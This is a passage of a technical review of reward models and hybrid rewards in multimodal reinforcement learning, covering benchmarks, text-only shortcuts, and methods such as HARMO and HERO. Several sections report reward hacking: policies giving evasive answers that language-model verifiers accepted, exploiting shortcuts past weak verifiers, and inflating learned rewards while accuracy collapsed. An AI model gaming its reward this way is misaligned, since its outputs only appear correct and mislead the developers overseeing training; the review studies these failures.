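| Safety (bias only) | 94.5 | 99.8 | 91.3 | 93.7 |
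| Short visual questions | 87.2 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 89.1 |
| Overall | 71.9 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 79.3 |

The model with the best overall score is the worst of the four on coding, where it barely beats guessing. The newer GPT-5.2 is about ten points better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics but about ten points worse on preference between long answers. Developers have released stronger models since, so scores are probably higher now, but an overall score would still be a poor basis for choosing a reward model for one task.

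Published scores can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated several models after finding inconsistencies in the original results. In one case, the original evaluation had always shown the better response first, which favours any reward model that tends to choose the first option.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests newer abilities with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing answers that mix text with images, and reasoning with images. It includes only pairs on which human experts strongly agreed, so debatable labels should affect the results less. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% to 80%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% to 75%, and GPT-4o 59%, while humans exceeded 90%. *MJ1* (2026), a judge trained later, achieved the best published result at the time with only three billion active parameters.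 Only the reasoning task closely resembles the triangle problem, since in the other three the judge must assess pictures.

Accuracy also varies within these tasks. A supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* splits the image-editing pairs by the dataset that supplied the prompts. Across the judges tested, accuracy ranged from 54% to 83% on edits to text inside images, but only from 49% to 72% on one set of general edits. A correction fitted to "image editing" as a whole would therefore mix easy and hard cases.

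### Judging without the picture

The best-supported explanation for uneven reliability is that multimodal reward models often judge the text and neglect the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested this with three public preference datasets: VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. All three favor faithful and helpful answers about images, but their makers produced the responses and labels in different ways. Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter multimodal model, and tested each reward model on all three datasets.

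Reward models were right an average of 91.4% of the time on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but only 68.1% on the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID had the largest gap, with 100% accuracy on its own test pairs and as little as 47.8% elsewhere, slightly worse than guessing. Experiments with different amounts of training data indicated that dataset size was not the main cause of these gaps.

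They then removed the images. The table shows accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A reward model given no images did almost as well as one given all of them, so the text of the two responses must contain clues to which one the annotators preferred. High accuracy on familiar pairs is therefore no evidence that a reward model uses the images, even when the questions are about them.

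The textual clues stop working on other datasets. Li and colleagues divided each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only reward model ranked correctly and pairs that it ranked incorrectly. The ordinary multimodal reward model received the images for both groups, but its accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. The gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data. A model that used images well would probably still show some gap, since pairs that one model gets wrong are more likely to be hard or mislabelled. But the size of the gap, together with the test without images, is strong evidence that the multimodal model relies on text.

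The POVID dataset shows how such a clue arises. Its bad responses are good ones with false details inserted, and these details often have nothing to do with the question. Suppose the question is what colour the frisbee is, and the bad response adds an invented bench. A reward model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant description without checking whether there is a bench. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded a pair of responses, both the text-only and the multimodal reward model scored the wrong one higher.

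They also suggest that training favours these clues because models tend to learn easy features first, and patterns are easier to find in a short text than in an image, which holds far more fine detail. Dividing the image into more patches, which gives the model more visual detail, affected how well it generalised but was not a general solution.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

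Li and colleagues' remedy trains two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, let $\mathcal{L}$ be the Bradley-Terry loss of the model with images and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the loss of the text-only model. The pair's weight in training the first model is

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

A score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 if the ranking is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. If the model with images ranks a pair correctly by a gap of 1 and the text-only model gets it wrong by the same gap, the weight is 1.31 / 1.62 = 0.81. If both are right by that gap, the weight is 0.5. If the text-only model is instead right by a gap of 3, its loss is about 0.05 and the weight falls to 0.14. Pairs that can be ranked correctly from the text alone therefore count for little. The developer discards the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no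 more compute than before.

With the remedy, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar ones. The gap between the two narrowed from 23.3 points to 11.7. Smaller models, with two and four billion parameters, improved by 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

A reward model can also neglect the image when it scores individual steps of a solution. *Grounding the Score* (2026) argues that such models fail to distinguish misreading the image from reasoning badly about it. If the policy reads the triangle's 50-degree angle as 60, the arithmetic in the next step, 180 − 60 − 60 = 60, is correct but uses the wrong angle. The paper's method lists the visual facts that each step relies on, compares them with a structured description of the image, and adjusts the step's reward accordingly. *MJ1* found that a structured procedure for tying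 a judge's verdict to the image raised its accuracy even without training, which suggests that some judges can extract more information from the image than they normally use.

### Length, style and missing examples

Response length is one clue a reward model can pick up from text, but whether longer or shorter responses are preferred differs between datasets. The preferred response is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs but in only 31.5% of POVID's, so always choosing the shorter response would work fairly well on POVID and badly on RLHF-V. Length explains only part of the problem, because the accuracy of text-only reward models fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets.

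Style also affects text-only reward models. The hard version of RM-Bench tests whether a model can ignore superficial cues such as length and formatting. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B scored 92.2% on the easy version and 47.8% on the hard one. Their own eight-billion-parameter model, which learned from users' reactions in real conversations, fell less, from 83.5% to 69.7%. They suggest that it learned not to reward length for its own sake because users complain about long but wrong answers.

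A reward model can also learn from its training data to recognise which model wrote a response. The responses in MM-RLHF, a human-ranked multimodal dataset, come from a fixed set of models, and the preferred ones often come from the stronger models. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model may then learn to treat those models' style as a sign of quality. A model they trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs scored 94.7% on the dataset's companion benchmark and 51.2% on another, VL-RewardBench. A model trained on the same number of pairs from their own dataset, in which the competing responses to a prompt mostly come from one model, scored 77.1% and 75.9%. The companion benchmark has only 170 pairs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of style from that of other differences between the datasets.

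Sometimes the cause is missing examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute their model's 52.6% on coding mainly to a lack of code in its preference data. Peng and colleagues found that even a few examples can matter a lot. They corrected 572 of about 186,000 labels, all from cases where a user had objected to a justified refusal. Without the corrections, their smaller model learned to prefer answering in almost every case. Its accuracy on prompts it should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts it should answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. Its accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by no more than about a point, so a benchmark without safety prompts would not have shown the problem.

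### When the policy leaves familiar ground

A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but the policy keeps changing during training and may start to produce responses unlike any in that set. The cross-dataset results show how unreliable the reward model's scores can then become. The collapse of captions under UnifiedReward may be an example.

Li and colleagues ran a simpler test that keeps the policy fixed. For each question in MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about images, they drew 64 responses from InternVL2-8B and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Like reinforcement learning, this favours unusual responses with high scores, but in a single step. GPT-4o then graded the chosen responses.

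| Reward model's training data | No selection | Ordinary reward model | Reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 43.4 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| POVID | 43.4 | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| RLHF-V | 43.4 | 39.9 | 44.5 |

With the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses gave worse results than taking a single response without selection. Reweighting fixed this, and the reweighted models also held up better as the number of candidates grew. The choice of dataset mattered more than reweighting, since the ordinary model trained on VLFeedback did better than the reweighted models trained on the other two datasets.

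Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that a reward model can remain useful on new responses as the policy changes, at least over a short run. They trained a text-only policy on about 20,000 prompts, using preference pairs that their reward model chose. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when it wrote new responses throughout training, but only to 58.6 when all the responses came from the initial policy.

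Benchmark accuracy can also predict how useful a judge is in practice. Hu and colleagues found that judges with higher accuracy on their benchmark were better at selecting good responses from a set of candidates. But the candidates in such a test come from a policy that is not learning from the judge. In reinforcement learning, each update makes high-scoring mistakes more common, so the share of misranked responses can grow during training even if the reward model doesn't change.

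## Does it help to score each kind of task with its own signal?

If a reward model is accurate on some tasks and poor on others, a developer can use it only for the tasks that have no verifier. In experiments on a small multimodal model, this raised mathematics scores by two to three points compared with using the reward model for everything. There is much less evidence about open-ended answers. Tasks with separate rewards also still affect each other, because every update changes the same model. One team saw scores fall across several domains when only some of its verifiers were weak.

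Scoring each kind of task with its own signal predates most multimodal work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a text-only model trained with rules for mathematics and code, and a reward model for everything else. The reward model checked responses against the known answer when a question had a free-form one, and judged creative writing without a reference answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), also on text-only models, lists three signals: rules, a judge that sees a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences that scores responses without one. In October 2025, Gulhane and Indurthi compared splitting the signals by task in this way with using a single reward model in multimodal training.

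### How HARMO builds a reward

They call their method HARMO, for Hybrid and Multi-Aspect Reward Modeling Optimization. It starts with a switch that depends on the task:

$$R^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} R^{\text{rule}} & \text{if a verifier can check the response} \\ R^{\text{RM}} & \text{if the task is open-ended} \end{cases}$$

Here $R^{\text{rule}}$ is the verifier's mark of right or wrong, and $R^{\text{RM}}$ is the score from Skywork-VL Reward, the seven-billion-parameter reward model. The verifier scores an answer to the triangle problem, and the reward model scores a description of the dog. Each response gets only one of these scores, whereas HERO, a text-only method, applies both a rule and a learned score to the same answer.

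One version replaces the reward model with a tiny embedding model, which has about 300 times fewer parameters and needs no preference data. The embedding model measures how similar a response is to a reference answer, so every open-ended prompt needs a reference answer.

HARMO then adds two behavioural rewards. The format reward is positive if the response puts its reasoning and its answer between the required tags, and negative if it does not. The length penalty, a guard against ever shorter answers, applies only to wrong ones:

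$$R^{\text{len}}_i = -\,\mathrm{clip}(\ell_{\min} - \ell_i,\ 0,\ P_{\max})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the wrong answer and $\ell_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest right answer in the same group. The clip function keeps the penalty between 0 and $P_{\max}$. The total reward is the plain sum of the three parts. Subtracting the group's average total reward from it gives the advantage.

Suppose the policy answers the triangle problem four times, always in the right format, and the maximum penalty is 0.5. The table leaves out the format reward because it is the same for every answer and cancels.

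| Answer | Length in tokens | Verifier | Length penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 120 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 70 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 80 | 60 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| 80 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |

Without the penalty, the advantages would be 0.5 for both right answers and −0.5 for both wrong ones. With it, training discourages the short wrong answer more than twice as strongly as the long one. A policy can therefore get a less negative advantage for a wrong answer by making it longer, although only a right answer gets a positive advantage here.

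The effect depends heavily on the maximum penalty. If the formula counts length in tokens, as in the example, a maximum of 0.5 gives a wrong answer that is one token too short the same penalty as one that is 60 tokens too short. With a maximum of 100, the second answer would lose 60 points, and the verifier's mark of 0 or 1 would hardly matter. Gulhane and Indurthi do not give the maximum or the size of the format reward, or say whether they rescaled the reward model's scores. Their appendix lists only general settings, such as eight rollouts per prompt.

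These omissions matter because the scale of each part of an unweighted sum determines how much it counts. A penalty of 0.5 is half the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong angle. If the learned scores for a photograph run from −5 to 5, the same penalty is only a twentieth of the range. Subtracting only the mean does not correct this imbalance.

The length penalty also needs a threshold score above which an answer counts as right. Any threshold between 0 and 1 works for the verifier. For open-ended prompts, a single threshold requires learned scores to be comparable across prompts, which training on pairs does not guarantee. Every description of one photograph might count as right and every description of another as wrong, and the penalty would have no effect in either case.

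### HARMO against a single reward model

The training set has 21,192 prompts, of which 16,192 are checkable, nearly all of them mathematics problems. The 5,000 open-ended prompts include questions about scanned documents, many of which have short, definite answers that a verifier could probably check too. Having so much checkable material makes the experiment favourable to a hybrid reward.

Gulhane and Indurthi trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a multimodal model with three billion parameters, and averaged results over three runs with different random seeds. The table gives averages computed from their scores on three mathematics benchmarks (MathVerse, MATH-Vision and MathVista) and on all five of their main benchmarks, which also include MMMU and MMMU-Pro. These two contain university-level questions in many subjects.

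| Reward | Mathematics | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.25 | 39.33 |
| Reward model for every prompt | 42.35 | 41.35 |
| Verifier and embedding model | 43.84 | 41.93 |
| Verifier and reward model | 44.36 | 42.52 |
| The same, with the format reward | 45.07 | 43.06 |
| The same, with format reward and length penalty (full HARMO) | 45.53 | 43.05 |

The percentages in the paper look larger than the gains in points because they are relative to the original model's score. Full HARMO's 16.0% improvement in mathematics is a gain of 6.3 points, and the 7.89% improvement with the reward model alone is a gain of 3.1 points.

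The verifier's share of the difference is unclear, because Gulhane and Indurthi don't say whether the run with the reward model alone also had a format reward. The hybrid scores they compare it with are identical to those they report elsewhere for the hybrid with a format reward. If the reward-model run had one too, the verifier added 2.7 points in mathematics. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the hybrid without a format reward, and the verifier added 2.0 points. In that case, the gain comes entirely from MATH-Vision and MathVista, since the reward model alone did slightly better on MathVerse (41.04 against 40.38).

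Either way, the hybrid is ahead, because a verifier judges mathematics answers more reliably than the reward model does. On Multimodal RewardBench, Skywork-VL Reward ranked 70.6% of mathematics pairs correctly, so it often scores a wrong solution above a correct one. A verifier that compares final answers rarely makes that mistake. Gulhane and Indurthi instead attribute the reward model's weaker result to a bias toward wordy explanations. They treat this bias as a lack of confidence calibration, though they did not measure the model's confidence.

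The evidence that the length penalty improves accuracy is weak. The penalty raised the mathematics average by about half a point but left the five-benchmark average unchanged. MathVerse rose by 2.6 points, MATH-Vision fell by 1.8, and both MMMU scores fell slightly. Gulhane and Indurthi describe the rise on MathVista, from 67.4 to 68.0, as part of a significant boost, but it amounts to six more correct answers out of 1,000. They don't report how much the three runs varied, so differences this small may be due to chance. The penalty did stop answers from getting shorter, as intended.

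They also applied full HARMO to a seven-billion-parameter model. The mathematics average rose from 47.10 to 50.18 and the five-benchmark average from 46.11 to 47.79. One table prints the five-benchmark averages in the MMMU column, which makes MMMU appear to have improved by 1.68 points. Another table gives the actual MMMU scores, which fell from 52.56 to 51.56. The 6.55% gain described in the text as "overall" is for mathematics alone, and the overall gain is 3.6%.

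Outside mathematics, both models' scores changed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks, which cover diagrams, charts and documents. Their scores on document questions fell by 0.7 and 0.3 points, even though the training set included 1,000 prompts of that kind scored by the reward model. All eight benchmarks have reference answers, so they don't measure whether HARMO improves open-ended answers, such as the description of the dog.

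### What the reward model adds to a verifier

Gulhane and Indurthi conclude that their combination of rewards does better than any single approach, but they did not test a verifier alone. The 5,000 prompts scored by the reward model may therefore have contributed nothing.

The mathematics average was 0.5 to 1.2 points higher when the reward model scored the open-ended prompts than when the embedding model did, depending on whether the embedding version had a format reward. The verifier scored the same prompts in both versions, which suggests that the signal for open-ended prompts can affect mathematics, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

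*SFT or RL?* (2025), the source of HARMO's training data, includes the missing comparison. It introduces the VLAA-Thinker models, which were trained using rules to score four types of answer (digits, multiple choice, mathematical expressions and boxes around objects) and a learned reward model to score answers to open-ended questions. This table shows results for the same three-billion-parameter model that HARMO used, though on a slightly different set of mathematics benchmarks.

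| Reward | MATH-Vision | MathVerse (vision only) | WeMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.9 | 31.2 | 22.9 | 25.3 |
| All four rules | 22.2 | 34.9 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| All four rules and the reward model | 24.4 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 31.5 |

Adding the reward model raised all three scores, by 2.5 points on average. This is the best direct evidence that a learned reward on open-ended prompts can improve results on checkable ones. However, the gain may come more from the extra training prompts than from the reward itself, because rules can't score open-ended questions and the rule-only run was probably trained without them. A run that scored those prompts with a crude signal, such as similarity to a reference answer, would help separate the two explanations.

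The choice of tasks mattered more than the reward model. Removing the multiple-choice reward from the rule-only version lowered the WeMath score from 30.1 to 18.4 and the average to 24.6, below the original model's average. Removing the reward for boxes changed the average by only 0.3 points.

The learned reward in *SFT or RL?* also differs from HARMO's in how it handles scale. Let $S(\hat{y})$ be the reward model's score for the policy's response and $S(y)$ its score for the reference answer. The reward is

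$$R^{\text{open}} = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-\beta\,(S(\hat{y}) - S(y))} & \text{if } S(\hat{y}) > S(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward approaches 1. If $\beta$ is 1, a response that beats the reference by 1 gets a reward of 0.63, and one that beats it by 3 gets 0.95. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, like the rule-based ones, so a photograph with widely spread scores cannot dominate the triangle. Subtracting the reference's score also removes any constant that the reward model adds to every response to that prompt. The price is that all responses worse than the reference get the same reward of 0. If the reference is very good, a whole group may score 0, and the policy learns nothing from the differences between its responses.

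A team that only wants better reasoning may not need a reward model. *MM-Eureka* (2025) describes training multimodal models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using only rule-based rewards, with 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for the correct format. The researchers found this enough to improve multimodal reasoning significantly. They left out reward models to reduce reward hacking.

### A verifier for each domain

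HARMO divides tasks into two kinds. The team behind *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two open multimodal models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, divides them much further, because one verifier does not suit all checkable tasks. In a mathematics problem, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer. If the task is to copy the text in a picture, they are not. The team's reward for text recognition is

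$$R = 1 - \frac{d(\text{answer}, \text{reference})}{\max(\text{length of answer},\ \text{length of reference})}$$

where $d$ is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the reference. Turning "43.0" into "43" takes two deletions, and the longer text has four characters, so the reward is 0.5. The mathematics verifier would give the same answer full marks.

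Other domains also have exceptions. For charts, the verifier accepts numbers within a certain percentage of the right value, because reading a bar's height is never exact. This doesn't apply to years, since a 1% tolerance would accept 2010 when the right answer is 2020. For physics and chemistry answers with units, a language model checks whether the answers match. For tasks that ask where objects are, the reward is the share of boxes that overlap enough with the correct ones.

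The GLM team also rewrote multiple-choice questions with a unique answer as questions without options, because a policy that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. By comparison, 46% of HARMO's checkable prompts are multiple choice.

Using language models as verifiers caused a different problem. In pilot runs of more than 500 iterations, the policy learned to give evasive answers, and some of the verifiers accepted them. It answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Several of the team's verifiers try exact matching first and use a language model only if that fails. This saves compute and still accepts right answers that are worded differently, but evasive answers never match exactly, so they always go to the language model.

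Even finding the final answer in a long response can go wrong. The team first had a language model extract it, which worked for simple questions but often failed when answers were varied, very long or repetitive. It now requires the policy to mark the final answer with special tokens, and gives a minimal reward to open-ended responses that contain them. Responses that mix Chinese and English extensively or repeat large blocks of text also get a low reward. To help catch errors in the rewards, the team recommends testing each verifier on typical outputs from its domain before training.

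### Weak verifiers and falling scores elsewhere

The GLM team reports a training run in which the verifier for science and mathematics was finely tuned, but the verifiers for other questions, about single images and about several images, were not. On the single-image questions, the policy adjusted its outputs in ways that raised the reward without raising accuracy. On the questions about several images, it found shortcuts that repeatedly got past the verifier.

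After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising, although its verifier was sound. The average score across multimodal benchmarks fell, and scores on three benchmarks related to science and mathematics (MMMU, MathVista and AI2D) dropped sharply. The team concludes that a single weak verifier can cause the entire training run to fail.

This is a serious warning for hybrid rewards. A switch prevents another task's faulty verifier from scoring geometry problems, but the same network answers every kind of question, so an update that makes a shortcut more likely on one task can change answers to others. Under GRPO, a shortcut stops affecting the update once every rollout in the group uses it, because the rewards are then equal, but by then the policy has already learned the shortcut.

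The evidence is a single observation, not a controlled experiment. The team doesn't report a run that repaired only the weak verifiers and kept everything else the same, and it says elsewhere that poor examples in the imitation stage and some training settings can also cause collapse. It also acknowledges studies in which random or imperfect rewards improved a model. Noise alone may be fairly harmless if it doesn't consistently favour any kind of answer. A shortcut is worse because the policy can exploit it repeatedly.

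### How other developers mix the two

HARMO uses a small training set and small models. Developers of larger open models use similar splits but combine the parts in different ways.

The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a router that picks a reward for each prompt according to its task. Rules score reasoning, counting and locating objects. Open-ended prompts go to one of two reward models, depending on whether they include an image. Xiaomi's team trained the reward models on the same prompts it later used to train the policy, hoping to limit reward hacking. The policy's responses can still come to differ from those the reward models were trained on, even though the prompts are the same.

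The team scales all rewards to between 0 and 1. The scaling matters less than it would in HARMO, because the team's version of GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training with rewards in two stages. The first covers mathematics, code, visual puzzles and other tasks that rules or running code can check. Alibaba's team used preliminary experiments to choose a fixed proportion of each task for every batch. The second stage combines rules with judges and covers a wider range of tasks, from captioning to reading clocks. The team values the precision of rules and the ability of judges to accept good answers in unusual wording.

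That second stage also targets unwanted behaviors, such as mixing languages, that are too rare for ordinary training to correct efficiently. If a model mixed languages in one response out of 1,000, a group of 16 rollouts would have only a 1.6% chance of including an example, so a penalty would rarely apply. The team collected prompts that tend to trigger these behaviors, so that the penalties apply often enough to have an effect.

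STEP3-VL uses different reward signals in separate training stages. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, the model trained for 600 iterations on checkable tasks, then 300 on open-ended ones, and finally 500 on checkable tasks again, this time learning to combine several earlier attempts at a problem. A verifier's scores for checkable tasks and a judge's scores for open-ended ones therefore never appear in the same batch. However, a later stage could weaken what the model learned in an earlier one. The team designed the open-ended stage to preserve the model's reasoning, but its description of the recipe includes no comparison with training on both kinds of task at once.

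| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | How training combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARMO | Rules | Reward model | Together, with format and length terms added |
| VLAA-Thinker | Rules | Reward model, relative to a reference answer | Together, with all rewards between 0 and 1 |
| MiMo-VL | Rules | Two reward models, with and without images | Together, with all rewards between 0 and 1 |
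| GLM-4.5V | Rules and language models, by domain | Reward model | Together, in proportions set by pilot runs |
| Qwen3-VL | Rules and running code | Judge with a reference answer | Reasoning first, then a mixed stage |
| STEP3-VL | Language model and geometric scores | Judge that compares with a stronger model's response | One after the other |

Opinions differ most on format rewards. HARMO's format reward raised the mathematics average by 0.7 points. MiMo-VL's developers use none, and in *SFT or RL?* a response gets 0 if the verifier cannot extract an answer from it. The GLM team warns that mixing format and correctness rewards can destabilise training when format errors are common, and recommends teaching the format in the imitation stage. These positions are compatible if HARMO's starting model made few format errors, but Gulhane and Indurthi do not report how many.

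MiMo-VL is one of the few papers to measure open-ended quality. Xiaomi's team collected real user prompts in Chinese and English and had GPT-4o choose between different models' answers. Mixed training raised the model's Elo rating by at least 22 points. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the improvement was modest. Because the team switched on all the rewards together, the result doesn't show which of them helped. The prompts also included reasoning problems, so better reasoning may account for part of the gain.

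### When tasks compete

Even with accurate rewards, different tasks can push a model toward conflicting behavior. The MiMo-VL team had difficulty getting mixed training to match the results of training on each task separately. The team suspects that response length is one cause, because rewards for reasoning made responses longer while rewards for counting and locating objects made them shorter. A model trained on both has to learn when to write at length, which a general length reward like HARMO's would not teach it. The team also names reward hacking and differences in difficulty between tasks as possible causes.

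The effects on its benchmark scores were uneven. Training included a reward for finding the moment in a video that matches a description, and the score on Charades-STA, a benchmark of that skill, rose from 38.5 to 50.0. The score on Video-MMMU, which tests what a model learns from educational videos, fell from 53.1 to 43.3, and the report does not explain the drop.

The GLM team tested more directly whether tasks compete with each other. It trained four versions of the same nine-billion-parameter model, each on one kind of task (science and mathematics, text and charts, locating objects, or operating computer interfaces), and a fifth version on all four. The mixed version beat every specialised one on science and mathematics, on text and charts, and on general questions about images, for which there was no training set. It did not do better at locating objects or operating interfaces.

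Each specialised version saw only as many examples as its domain contributed to the mixture, so the mixed version had far more training in total. The experiment shows that adding other domains can help, but it does not establish that mixing is the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Training on one domain also helped with others. The version trained only on computer interfaces improved on all five groups of benchmarks, probably because using an interface requires reading, locating and reasoning.

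*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) describes a later model from the same developer that extends this approach. The model is trained jointly on more than 30 categories of task, each with one or more verifiers, which can be rules or models. A separate system combines the verifiers' outputs into a reward, and developers can configure how it does this for each task. Every example is labeled with its source, so the team can track the reward and success rate for each source. This would help them spot a reward that rises suspiciously fast in one domain, but they would need an independent test to tell whether accuracy has risen too.

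Scores rose on most of the skills that *GLM-5V-Turbo* covers, including by 7.7 points on understanding charts and 4.9 on operating a computer, but by only 0.2 on a programming benchmark. Skills left out of training sometimes declined, especially those unlike anything in it, whereas the earlier GLM report had found that skills left out of training held up quite well. The newer team suggests that training may concentrate the model's capacity and reasoning patterns on the tasks it includes.

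If that is right, leaving out a task because it lacks a good reward has its own downside. The team suggests training on a related task that is easier to score. For instance, rewarding the model for turning a single picture of an interface into code can support longer programming tasks with many rounds of changes.

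## How can a rule and a learned score judge the same answer?

A verifier can fail a right answer because of how it is written, and a reward model can score a wrong answer too highly because it reads well. HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) uses both signals on every answer. The verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, and the reward model ranks answers only within each group. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested HERO on text-only mathematics. On problems whose answers are hard to verify, the model trained with HERO scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% when trained with the verifier alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. Multimodal experiments with related designs also support letting the verifier limit the learned score, but none of them tests HERO itself.

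### The mistakes each signal makes

Tao and colleagues first measured the errors of several checkers. Three language models each answered 250 problems whose answers were awkward to check, such as formulas or lists of solutions. The reported error rates imply that about 52% of the 750 answers were right.

| Checker | Right answers accepted (recall) | Accepted answers that are right (precision) | Wrong answers accepted |
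|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Best rule | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, scores of at least 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, at least 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, at least 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, at least 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

The strict rule rejects "f(x) = 2x" only because the answer is in a box and the reference is not. The best rule handles such differences, but still rejects almost a third of the right answers. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepts most of those at a threshold of 1, but it also accepts nearly half of the wrong answers. Raising the threshold makes it accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. At 7, it makes both errors more often than the best rule does.

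A fixed threshold requires more of the reward model than GRPO does, because GRPO only compares answers to the same problem. In a sample of training groups with both right and wrong answers, the reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time on average, with a median of 92%. But in 13.7% of the groups, it did about as well as guessing.

### Why a weighted average is not enough

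Suppose the policy answers a problem four times. The verifier gives the first two answers a 1 and the other two a 0, and the reward model gives the four answers scores of 5, 1, 4 and −2. If both signals have a weight of 0.5, the second answer, which is right, gets a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The third, which is wrong, gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. The wrong answer gets the higher reward because the verifier can change the reward by only half a point, while the learned scores differ by several points.

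Tao and colleagues write that such blending often destabilises training. They tried verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The best version, with equal weights, scored 58.7% on easy-to-verify benchmarks and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, the 250-problem benchmark described above. Training with the verifier alone gave 58.3% and 61.0%. These final scores suggest that the reward model added almost nothing, though they don't show a collapse.

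Training with the reward model alone collapsed when the problems were hard to verify. Within 150 steps, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. Training on easy-to-verify problems remained stable, and accuracy levelled off near 80%. The reward model was trained mostly on problems with checkable answers, which may be why it was easier to exploit on hard-to-verify ones.

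### Keeping the score inside a band

HERO keeps the verdict as the main signal. It sorts the answers to a prompt by verdict, then rescales the learned scores within each group to fit a narrow band around 0 or 1. Write $s$ for an answer's learned score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ for the lowest and highest scores among answers with the same verdict. The reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

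The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Rejected answers get rewards from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, and accepted answers get rewards from $1-\beta$ to $1+\beta$. As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one. The table applies the formula to the four answers above, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.1. The advantages use the full GRPO formula.

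| Verdict | Learned score | HERO reward | Advantage with reward model alone | Advantage with equal blend | Advantage with HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.37 | −0.17 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.78 |
| 0 | −2 | −0.1 | −1.46 | −1.52 | −1.18 |

The reward model alone and the blend both discourage the right answer that scored 1 and encourage the wrong answer that scored 4. HERO reverses both. It also gives the policy something to learn from when the verifier accepts every answer or rejects every answer, since the learned scores still differ.

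### More weight for prompts with varied scores

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that depends on how widely the learned scores vary:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar{\sigma})}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for the prompt, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is its running average over prompts. The paper's main text sets $w_{\min}$ to 0.5, $w_{\max}$ to 2 and $k$ to 5, so a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25. A spread one point above average gives 1.99, and one point below gives 0.51. (The appendix lists 0.4, 3 and 6 instead.)

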